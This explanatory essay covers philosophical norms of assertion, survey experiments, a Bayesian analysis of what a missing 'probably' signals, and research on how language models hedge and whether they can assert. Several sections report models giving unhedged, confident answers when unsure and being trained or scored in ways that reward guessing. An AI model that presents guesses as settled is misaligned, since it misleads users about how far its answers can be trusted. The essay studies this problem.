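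Many ordinary statements are less likely to be true than they sound. For example, a host with 98 acceptances for a gala might say that 98 guests are coming. If each guest has an independent 1% chance of dropping out, the probability that all of them come is $0.99^{98}$, or about 37%.

Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to calling these guesses or predictions and reserving "assertion" for something stronger, but they ask how to tell the two apart without defining assertion as the stronger one. They also don't think the speaker has left "I think" unspoken. "Joe will win" can't mean the same as "I think that Joe will win", because a speaker can add "but I don't know" to the second but not to the first.

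They also point to how people ask for statements and report them. People ordinarily ask "What do you think will happen in the race?" to get someone to say "Joe will win", while "What are you certain of about the election?" would get only dull answers. If Liam tells Mark that John will bring Indian food, Mark can tell others that Liam thinks so, but it would be odd for him to report, on that basis alone, that Liam is certain or thinks he knows. This point about reports is their most relevant argument for the ferry visitor, because it concerns what a listener may conclude about a speaker's state of mind.

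They don't think "How do you know?" shows that assertion requires knowledge. Suppose Liam says he doesn't know what food John will bring, Mark presses him for his opinion, and Liam answers, "He'll get Indian." It would be absurd for Mark to then ask how he knows. They also note that "Are you sure?" is a normal response to an unhedged statement, while "Do you think that?" sounds hostile or redundant. If the speaker had already presented herself as sure, "Are you sure?" should sound just as bad. They conclude that listeners assume the speaker believes what she says but have to ask whether she is certain.

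Moorean sentences are harder to explain away. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a quiz contestant who says he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. When the host tells him to guess, he says, "The war started in 1760" (it was 1756). He can say each of these things separately, but he can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." A knowledge norm can't explain the difference, since the answer by itself would already break the norm. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" is odd in the same way, yet nobody thinks people should say only what they would bet their lives on.

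Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively explain this with a rule they call Epistemic Posturing, which requires speakers to act as if they are absolutely certain of something while they assert it. The pretence ends with the assertion, so the contestant can say in a new sentence that he was guessing. They admit they don't know why such a rule would exist. If the rule does exist, the clerk's statement shows that she was acting certain while she made it, and her actual confidence could be much lower.

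This account assumes that speakers trade accuracy against informativeness, and that they should say the strongest thing they believe about the question, even if that belief is only a best guess. "John will bring something for dinner," for example, is almost certain to be true but nearly useless. The acceptable risk of error varies with the situation. A witness under oath should stick to what she is sure of, while a shopper asking where the squash is just wants a helpful pointer.

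### Van Elswyk and Benton's defence of a strong standard

Van Elswyk and Benton replied in 2023 that none of this weakens the case for requiring knowledge. They argue that a person who asks "What do you think?" and hears "Joe will win" gets more than he asked for. They compare this to German, where a speaker can mark in a question what kind of evidence he expects and get an answer with stronger backing. They also dispute how natural the unhedged answer sounds. The native speakers they consulted who weren't philosophers or linguists overwhelmingly preferred a hedged version, and for the quiz, everyone they asked preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760."

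They agree that Mark can't ask Liam how he knows, but they think this is because both men already take it for granted that Liam doesn't know. People don't normally ask questions that conflict with what everyone present accepts. Similarly, a teacher who has coaxed a guess out of a pupil can't then ask how the pupil knows. They also point out that "You don't know that!" sounds hostile, just as "Do you think that?" does, which is puzzling if the speaker never purported to know. As for Mark's report, journalists often write that an expert "thinks" something without suggesting that she doesn't know it.

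They add that Epistemic Posturing would explain the odd sentences but wouldn't protect listeners from bad information. They argue that this protection would have to come from another rule, one that requires knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst also have a rule that speakers should say what they believe, but a belief held with 25% confidence wouldn't protect listeners much.

The point about journalists doesn't explain why "Liam is certain" would be such a leap.

 

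Much of the rest of the dispute depends on whether "Joe will win" sounds natural from someone who doesn't know that he will, and each pair of philosophers relies on different judgments about that.

### What ordinary speakers accept

Turri put such questions to larger numbers of people. In his best-known story, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Nearly everyone said that Maria should tell the guest she has one when the inventory was right, but the large majority said that she shouldn't when it was wrong, although her evidence was the same. When participants were asked what she should say in the second version, they most often chose that she "probably" owns one.

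Turri, Ori Friedman and Keefner also compared knowledge with confidence directly. They told participants about Alicia, who examines the water at a beach that the health department has wrongly declared unsafe. One group read that she thinks the water is safe, another that she is certain, and another that she knows. Only the group that read that she knows tended to agree that she should tell other swimmers, so being certain of something true wasn't enough. But readers can also infer from "knows" that Alicia has good grounds, which they can't infer from "is certain", so the result fits the justified-belief norm about as well as the knowledge norm.

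In Kneer's experiments, most people approved of a speaker stating something that they didn't think the speaker knew. In the first, 337 Americans read about June and the station clock. When the stopped clock happened to be right, 38% of those asked what June should say thought that she knew the time, but 95% thought that she should say it was 5:30. In the second, 350 people read about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. When Jill had replaced it with another American car and Bob didn't know, 32% said that he knew she drove an American car, but 97% said that it would be appropriate for him to say so.

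Another of Kneer's experiments varied the speaker's evidence. Carlos, at an airport, tells a woman that the Paris flight leaves from gate 24. He has either read this on the departures screen or failed to find the flight and gone on a hunch. Of 149 participants, 93% accepted the statement when he had read it and 16% when he had a hunch, although 85% agreed that he believed his hunch. Belief without good evidence apparently wasn't enough, at least when a stranger needed the information to catch a flight.

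*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) repeated the car and airport stories in three languages with 1,091 people. When Bob's belief was false but justified, 80% of American, 75% of German and 83% of Japanese participants said he should state it. For Carlos's hunch, the figures were 12%, 7% and 2%.

### Why the results conflict

Reuter and Brössel gave 213 people variants of Maria's story in which she has already answered the guest and the record is wrong. They changed "should" to "permitted" for some participants, and for others removed the remark that Maria knew her database was imperfect. Each change made people much more lenient.

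Turri replied to each set of critics with a new experiment. In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri objects that Kneer offered a plain yes or no about what Bob should say, but asked whether Bob "really knows" or "merely believes" it, which pushes readers to step outside Bob's point of view. Turri varied the options for both questions in a study with 201 participants. When the belief was false, 60% said that Bob "knows" and 2% that he "actually knows", and the share who said he should make the statement fell just as steeply. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a preregistered study with 210 participants, Turri deleted only the remark about the imperfect inventory and found no effect.

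The table gives the share of participants who approved of a false statement by a speaker with good evidence.

| Source | Story | Does it say the speaker is unaware of the mistake? | Question | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* | Watch | No | Should she say it? | 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch, with doubt | No | Should she? | 18.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch, with doubt | No | Was she permitted to? | 77% |
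| Reuter and Brössel | Watch, without doubt | Yes | Should she? | 62.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch, without doubt | Yes | Was she permitted to? | 88% |
| Kneer | Clock | Yes | Should she? | 65% |
| Kneer | Clock | Yes | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
| Turri | Car | Yes | Should he, or should he not? | 93% |
| Turri | Car | Yes | Actually should, or only thinks he should? | 22% |

Even with the same word, "should", Turri's own figures range from 19% for the watch to 93% for the car. One difference is that the car story says Bob doesn't know about the change. When Reuter and Brössel removed Maria's doubts, they also added that the fault was "unbeknownst to Maria", which Turri's version doesn't say. That phrase may have affected the results more than removing the doubts did, by inviting readers to judge the statement from Maria's point of view.

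"Should" is ambiguous in the same way. A reader who knows that the watch is missing may say that Maria shouldn't claim to have it, just as they might say that a traveller shouldn't take a road she doesn't know has flooded. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, found that most people take the question to be about the speaker's interests, and that when the wording rules this out, they overwhelmingly accept justified false statements. By contrast, *The distinctive “should” of assertability* (2017) reports that truth predicted people's answers better than morality, rationality or etiquette did. Kneer and Marsili (2025), in *The Truth about Assertion and Retraction*, suggest that truth decides whether a statement succeeds but not whether the speaker was allowed to make it, which would accommodate both findings. The two sides are also closer than they appear, because Turri treats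 knowledge as a central norm that allows exceptions.

The dispute over unlucky speakers matters less to the visitor than it seems, because a clerk with a misprinted timetable is just as sure of the time as a clerk with a correct one. These experiments varied truth, evidence and luck. They didn't test whether a speaker may state something she thinks is 70% likely, so they provide little evidence about Mandelkern and Dorst's 55% example.

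### What each standard would imply about the ferry

None of these norms specifies a percentage, so any figures are rough. If the standard is certainty, the visitor can infer that the clerk's credence is close to 100%, at least by the standards of a harbour office. If it is knowledge, he can infer a credence well above 90% and a source such as a timetable, since a high probability alone isn't enough. If it is justified belief, he can infer perhaps 80% or more, though on Lackey's version that figure describes the strength of the clerk's evidence, and she might privately doubt the time she gives. On the weak view, 21:40 need only be her best guess. If she gives it 45%, with 21:10 at 30% and 22:15 at 25%, she may still say "21:40" in a relaxed enough conversation.

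A visitor who will be stranded if he misses the boat isn't having a relaxed conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst agree that when someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a person who isn't sure shouldn't answer "It's open", though "I think it's open" would be fine. So even on their view, the visitor can usually expect a clerk on duty to have more than a best guess. The hostile reception for Carlos's hunch supports the same conclusion.

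The standard is lower for quiz answers and forecasts because everyone can see that the speaker may not know. A contestant who answers "1760" implies only that no other year seemed better to him, and someone who says "It's going to rain" about next Tuesday implies little more. The same clerk can give a report and a forecast within a minute. When she says "It leaves at 21:40", she is reporting a timetable. If the visitor then asks whether the boat will sail in tomorrow's gale and she says "It'll sail", she is forecasting, and he should take her to be less sure.

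## How much does a missing hedge tell the reader?

In the Quantity route, the visitor assumed that an unsure clerk would have hedged. He can infer a lot from a missing "probably" if this clerk says it whenever she has doubts, but nothing if she never says it. He can work out how much to infer by replacing the assumption with the probability that she hedges when unsure.

### Bayes' rule for a missing hedge

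The visitor needs three figures. One is how often the clerk is sure when people ask her this kind of question. The other two make up her hedging rate: how often she hedges when unsure, and how often when sure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

$$P(\text{sure} \mid \text{no hedge}) \propto P(\text{no hedge} \mid \text{sure}) \times P(\text{sure})$$

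The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a percentage, the visitor works out the same product for "unsure", then divides the product for "sure" by the sum of the two.

Linguists use this rule in the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models that puts Grice's reasoning into probabilities. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, use the framework to study words such as "might". The listener in these models imagines a speaker who picks the most informative expression after allowing for its drawbacks, including any dislike she has of using it, and then reasons backwards from her words to what she had in mind. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) point out in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* that this requires a list of the things she might have said instead, which researchers often write by hand. A visitor who already knows the clerk's hedging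 rate doesn't need to imagine a speaker and can put the rate straight into the formula.

Suppose the clerk is sure of 700 of every 1,000 answers she gives. She hedges 10% of those and 80% of the other 300, which leaves 630 unhedged answers that she is sure of and 60 that she isn't. So she is sure of 630 of her 690 unhedged answers, or 91%.

Now suppose that a chatbot has high model confidence just as often, in 700 answers out of 1,000. It hedges 5% of those answers and 15% of the rest, so it gives 665 unhedged answers with high confidence and 255 without. The chance that an unhedged answer has high confidence is therefore 72%, barely more than the 70% that the visitor could have assumed before reading it.

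Suppose also that both speakers are right 95% of the time when sure and 40% of the time when unsure. The clerk's unhedged answers are then right about 90% of the time, and the chatbot's about 80%. A visitor who trusts the chatbot's unhedged answers as much as the clerk's will expect about one in ten to be wrong, when about one in five are.

| Speaker | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Chance of being sure, given no hedge | Accuracy of unhedged answers |
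|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 80% | 10% | 91% | 90% |
| Chatbot | 15% | 5% | 72% | 80% |
| Someone who never hedges | 0% | 0% | 70% | 79% |
| Someone who hedges half of all answers at random | 50% | 50% | 70% | 79% |

A missing hedge provides no information if the speaker hedges as often when sure as when unsure. Whether she never hedges or hedges at random half the time, the visitor's confidence stays at 70%.

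Even if the chatbot stopped hedging the answers it is sure of, the chance that it is sure of an unhedged answer would be no higher than 73% as long as it hedged only 15% of the answers it is unsure of. To make a missing hedge much more informative, it would have to hedge far more often when unsure. Its hedges are informative, since it is sure of only 44% of the answers it hedges, but they appear in just 8% of its answers. A user who notices that the hedges are informative may wrongly assume that a missing hedge is too.

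How often the speakers are sure of their answers also matters. On seasonal timetables for small harbours, both might be sure of only 30% of them. The probability that a speaker is sure, given an unhedged answer, would then be 66% for the clerk and 32% for the chatbot.

### How often do language models hedge?

Researchers can count a model's hedges, but they can only estimate when it is unsure. Many therefore compare how often it hedges in right and wrong answers. This only approximates the formula's comparison of sure and unsure answers, because a model that has learned last summer's timetable can be sure of an answer that is now wrong.

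Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. At that rate, a reader can infer almost nothing from a missing hedge. Across other prompts, most of which asked for such expressions, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and uncertainty in 14%. The wording tracked accuracy to some extent, but the models were right in only 53% of the answers they marked as certain, compared with 32% of those they marked as uncertain.

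Newer models still hedge sparingly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 hedged unprompted. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Overall, 44% of their answers were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones. So a reader seeing no hedge could raise their estimate of an answer's accuracy only from 56% to 60%.

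These models' right answers were 1.2 times as likely to be unhedged as their wrong ones, which is much closer to the invented chatbot's ratio of 1.1 than to the clerk's 2.5. The real models may hedge a little more than these figures suggest, because the researchers told them to be concise and didn't count words such as "likely" as hedges.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a vital detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody could be sure of the answer to that one, though some of the other shortened questions still contained strong clues. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions. Yet they hedged only about 22% of these answers, compared with 14% for the full questions. They said who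 or what they had assumed the question was about, or mentioned that something was missing, in just 27 of 471 answers.

The models therefore showed uncertainty more by not answering than by hedging. They gave an unhedged answer to about 85% of the full questions and 52% of the incomplete ones. A reader who knows that a chatbot sometimes declines to answer can learn a little from the fact that it answered.

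*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* comes closer to what the formula needs, because it compares wording with model confidence rather than with accuracy. The researchers told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use hedges when uncertain. They then calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge, and did the same for sentences with no hedge.

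Most models ranked these expressions fairly consistently across question sets, largely because of the unhedged sentences. When the researchers left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be a steadier guide to its confidence than which hedge it picks, at least when someone has asked it to hedge. These results can't go straight into the formula because average confidence isn't a hedging rate.

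### Why models leave out the hedge

One proposed cause is training that rewards decisive answers because people prefer them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

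Zhou and colleagues tested an open-source reward model with questions about capital cities, changing only how the reply began. Openings that expressed neither certainty nor uncertainty scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. They also found that models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before training with a reward model, and more expressions of certainty than hedges afterward.

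The bias was much smaller in the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the answers people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since the hedged answers may also have been worse. Differences in quality can't explain the reward model's scores, because the replies it scored differed only in their openings. People slightly preferred answers with neither hedges nor expressions of certainty.

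Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a chatbot has a 40% chance of being right about the ferry, guessing scores 0.4 points on average and declining scores nothing. Even with a 1% chance, guessing has the higher average score. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

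OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

The older o4-mini has the higher accuracy score, although a reader has much more reason to believe an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini.

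Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple way to reduce errors on the same test. Each of four models answered every question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy dropped for the other three models too, so a developer who judged only by accuracy would reject the method.

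The remedy they propose is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect to gain from answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. If $t$ is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. With the penalties stated, declining when the two answers disagreed raised the scores of all four models.

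This argument explains guessing better than it explains a missing "probably". Kalai and colleagues write that such tests give no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That is true of "I don't know", but a grader who checks only the time would presumably give full marks to "It probably leaves at 21:40". The tests give models no reason to add the hedge, but adding it doesn't necessarily lower their score. The tests may explain why the visitor gets an answer at all, while the raters' preferences explain why it has no hedge.

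The tests also don't fully determine what a model does. In the 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions without any special instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1%.

### Can readers learn a chatbot's hedging rate?

People adjust to how others use words of uncertainty. In Schuster and Degen's experiments, participants saw a child ask for a gumball of a particular colour. An adult who could see into the machine then told her how likely she was to get one. Participants differed in what they expected a typical adult to say. After listening to an unusually cautious or confident speaker for a short time, they changed what they expected that speaker to say and interpreted the speaker's words differently.

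In the model that best fitted these results, listeners learn both what a speaker means by a word and which words she prefers. Schuster and Degen give the example of someone who strongly dislikes saying "almost certainly". If she says it will probably snow, a listener who knows this can't infer that she is less than almost certain, because she would have said "probably" in either case. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot hardly ever says "probably" can't infer much when it leaves the word out. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports that listeners also form separate expectations for different speakers, which would help someone who uses more than one chatbot.

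Schuster and Degen's adaptation experiments compared "might" with "probably", so they concern which hedge a speaker chooses rather than whether she hedges at all. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes better evidence that people can stop drawing an inference altogether. In an eye-tracking study, Grodner and Sedivy had people follow spoken instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners usually find the tall cup sooner when there is also a short one, because they assume the speaker had a reason for saying "tall".

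Listeners showed no sign of this effect when the speaker misnamed objects and kept adding needless descriptions, and the experimenters had said that the speaker had an impairment that affected language. In a later study by Gardner and colleagues, the effect also disappeared when the speaker's odd behaviour was the only evidence listeners had. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, cite a similar result that people interpret "some" differently if a speaker is consistently under-informative.

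Readers could therefore learn to ignore a chatbot's missing hedges, but they would need feedback on whether a hedge was needed. Someone who can see the cups notices at once when "tall" is unnecessary, but the visitor who reads "21:40" can't tell from the screen whether the chatbot should have hedged.

He could check its unhedged answers against a timetable, but he would have to check a lot of them. Suppose he wants to know whether they are right 90% of the time, like the clerk's, or only 80%. In 20 answers, he should expect two mistakes if the rate is 90% and four if it is 80%. But a chatbot that is right 80% of the time will make two or fewer mistakes in about a fifth of such batches, so he could easily take it for the better one. A hundred answers would usually be enough to tell the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that people who learned after each answer whether it was right could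 use a fictional assistant's hedges almost perfectly after about 20 rounds, but that assistant hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

Ordinary use gives much poorer feedback. A visitor who treats an unhedged departure time as settled won't look it up, so he will mostly check the answers that came with a hedge. If he misses his boat, he learns only that one unhedged answer was wrong.

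He also can't learn from a timetable whether the chatbot was unsure or sure but wrong. To find out, he could repeat the question in several new conversations, as researchers do to estimate a model's confidence. If the times differ and none is hedged, he has learned that the chatbot leaves out hedges when its answers vary.

What a user learns about a model's hedging on one subject may not carry over to others. In the comparison of 13 models, the researchers used GPT-5's average confidence behind each expression to predict its confidence in new sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average for the same kind of question and 0.26 for other kinds. New versions of a model may also behave differently. In the measurements by Sadi and colleagues, Gemma 3 hedged 19% of its wrong answers and Gemma 4 hedged 39%. A user who had learned the older model's habits from history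 questions would have to start again with the newer one, and perhaps again when asking about another subject.

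## Can a chatbot assert anything, and does the inference to confidence require it?

Norms of assertion govern how sure a chatbot has to be only if it makes assertions. If it asserts something when it answers "The last ferry leaves at 21:40", the visitor can hold it to whatever standard he would apply to the harbour clerk. *The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that chatbots do assert. When a model with no access to a calendar states "The meeting is at 3 PM", the essay classes this as an assertion that claims knowledge. Other writers think this credits the model with too much, though they disagree about what it lacks.

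### The case for and against

People use chatbots largely because the answers are right often enough to be useful, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, count this as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, since many philosophers hold that assertion aims at truth. They also point out that chatbots seem to use sentences for different purposes. Few users will mind if a chatbot makes up a ferry for a short story, but they would call the same sentence a hallucination if it answered a question about timetables. That complaint makes sense only if the chatbot presents some of its sentences as facts. And when a user challenges an answer, a chatbot can defend, explain or withdraw it, much as a person would.

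On the other hand, producing a sentence isn't enough to assert it. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't asserted it, and neither have ants that happen to trace the words in sand. Critics variously argue that chatbots don't understand their sentences, have no beliefs or intentions, can't track what a listener thinks, or aren't subject to the norms that make an utterance an assertion.

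Williams and Bayne reply that these objections mostly show that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. For example, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true, so the patterns behaved somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo, but she may not yet grasp what assertion demands. They call this proto-assertion and suggest that chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mix of abilities from the toddler's.

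Green and Michel had already rejected the idea of a partial speech act in 2022, arguing that asserting, like promising or betting, is something one either does or doesn't do. The visitor can also infer little about confidence from the category of proto-assertion, because Williams and Bayne don't say how sure a proto-asserter has to be.

Chatbots may have an implicit grasp of the norms of assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by asking 12 language models about a speaker, Robin, who sincerely says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models judged this Moorean sentence to make less sense than an ordinary one and more sense than a contradiction, as people do. In another version, Robin is reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. This change raised the share of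 answers that accepted her words by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, it raised the share by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

So the models' answers depended on whether Robin was asserting or reading aloud. But the models often attributed a different state of mind to a speaker than the one in which they would have used the same sentence themselves, and some mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. A chatbot that can explain what is wrong with "It leaves at 21:40, but I don't believe it" may still state 21:40 when its model confidence is low.

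### Nothing to lose

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for an asserter. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be likely continuations. "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" could be a likely continuation of a thriller, whether or not it is true. Bonard objects that such a model might have acquired other goals in training, such as working out what a writer meant. This objection matters less for the chatbots people use, because Butlin and Viebahn accept that fine-tuning a model to give correct or well-supported answers may give it a descriptive function.

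They think that fine-tuned models still fail the second requirement. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, sanctions work on three conditions:

1. People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track a chatbot's record, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to what people find credible. But the third condition requires interests, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think current systems are conscious or care about anything. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It satisfies the first two conditions, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and it seems odd to say it asserts the temperature.

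Schlangen (2025), in the talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that when users abandon bad chatbots and developers retrain them, they hold a model to account only in aggregate. The chatbot faces no consequences for its statement about the ferry.

The third condition is harder to defend for children. Williams and Bayne note that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, though adults correct her and gradually come to trust her more. They conclude that a speaker who partly meets the conditions is a partial asserter. They say the recalibrating thermometer still doesn't count as a partial asserter, because it can't explain its readings or switch from stating to joking.

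### What users owe a chatbot

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, disputes a different assumption, that the chatbot is cooperative. A cooperative speaker considers her listener's goal when she decides what to say. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and argues that people who receive it in a joint activity ought to return it, because otherwise they are free riding. A visitor who walks off while a clerk is mid-sentence owes her an apology or an explanation, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the tab while it is answering. He would have owed the chatbot discursive respect if it had been showing him any, so Almotahari concludes that it was not, and that it is not a cooperative speaker.

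When human assertion goes well, the listener gains knowledge because the speaker cared about getting things right for them. Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for speech that draws on the ability to pass on knowledge in this way, and concludes that current language models can't assert.

The argument depends on the claim that being shown respect always creates an obligation to return it, but Almotahari allows exceptions. Adults can show discursive respect to very young children without the children owing them any, because they are so unequal. An opponent could say that people and chatbots are unequal too, and that the visitor may owe the chatbot nothing because nothing can hurt it, even though it reliably takes his goal into account. Almotahari answers that a disposition that played the same role as respect would create the same obligation, but the opponent denies this.

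In an earlier paper, Freiman and Miller raised another difficulty by asking why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words. Travellers seem to learn from both in the same way. Almotahari replies that they don't, because the employee's cooperation is part of what entitles them to take her word, whereas a reliable machine would be more like a macaque whose calls reliably signal danger. On this account, the visitor can still learn the ferry time from a chatbot that has asserted nothing.

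### The company as the speaker

Perhaps somebody else is asserting through the chatbot. Philip Nickel's model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he is making the request. On a proxy account, the company behind the chatbot would be in the father's position.

The account is harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody at the company has ever thought about this ferry, whereas the father did want flour. Williams and Bayne regard the lack of a clear principal as a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots. The account works better when an organisation adopts everything its system produces, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI issues traffic fines. A similar case would be a ferry operator that puts a chatbot on its own website, connects it to the timetable and tells passengers to rely on it.

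Butlin and Viebahn have a further objection that applies even there. A proxy who reads out a script only relays someone else's words, and chatbots seem to do more than that. A proxy who can choose her own words makes assertions about what her principal thinks, so she has to meet the usual requirements for assertion herself. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also disputes whether naming the owner settles who is answerable to the user.

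If the company is the speaker, the visitor can infer only that the company is sure of 21:40, not that the chatbot is. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot may have some confidence in its system as a whole, but it has none in this particular time.

### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning, because the system has no intentions and follows no linguistic conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a similar conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Mallory argues that people who read these outputs aren't simply confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop and the chatbot is a character who speaks. On this view, Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy with ELIZA, wasn't deluded, because she was responding to a fiction,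 as people do when they cry at a play.

People can still learn about the real world through the game. Someone who tells a friend "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" has said something literally false, since Siri says nothing outside the game, but the friend learns when the film starts. Mallory compares this to a calculator. Users treat the marks on its screen as an answer to their question, and can rely on it because its outputs correspond systematically to correct sums. Whether they can rely on a chatbot depends on how it works and what data it learned from.

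Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot merely a more convincing prop than a calculator, although chatbots also seem closer to human speakers in substance. Mallory also admits that some users aren't pretending, such as a person who argues with a bot on Twitter without realising it is a bot. A visitor who thinks a staff member is typing the ferry time isn't pretending either.

In a 2026 version of the view, which *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses, Ruyant holds that a language model represents what would count as appropriate language and that its outputs are props. He limits this claim to systems that don't learn from direct contact with the world. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* adds that a model trained on text inherits the traces of people's testimony without their standing as witnesses, and predicts that training preserves the general patterns of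 a practice more consistently than who said something, where it came from or what would count against it. If so, a model could reproduce the confident style of a timetable but lose the information about which summer the timetable was for.

### Does it depend on the definition?

In the talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili traces much of the disagreement to different ideas of what assertion requires. Marsili doesn't defend any one of them, but argues that machine outputs satisfy some more fully than others, which would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) also argues that the answer depends on the framework. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) and propose widening the human-centred concept until it fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever would first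 have to produce the wider theory and then show that it improves on the existing ones.

Pluralism may well be right about the word "assertion", but it leaves open which sense should matter to the visitor. He needs a speaker who can take on a commitment if he wants someone to complain to, but something much less demanding might do if he only wants to catch the ferry.

### Informative without being asserted

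*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a thermometer to illustrate a distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Edward Craig, between a mere source and an informant. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it doesn't believe the reading or vouch for it. They check whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they treat a person as an informant, whose sincerity they can judge and whose retractions matter. Chatbots don't fit neatly into either category, and Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a separate category of technology-based beliefs for what people learn from them.

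Unlike a thermometer, a station announcement uses sentences. Suppose a computer assembles "The 21:40 to the harbour leaves from platform 2" from recorded words and live departure data. A proxy theorist would say that the railway is asserting this. But if the railway had gone bankrupt at noon and its computer and trains had kept running for the rest of the day, nobody would be left to take responsibility for the announcement, and a passenger who followed it would still find her train on platform 2.

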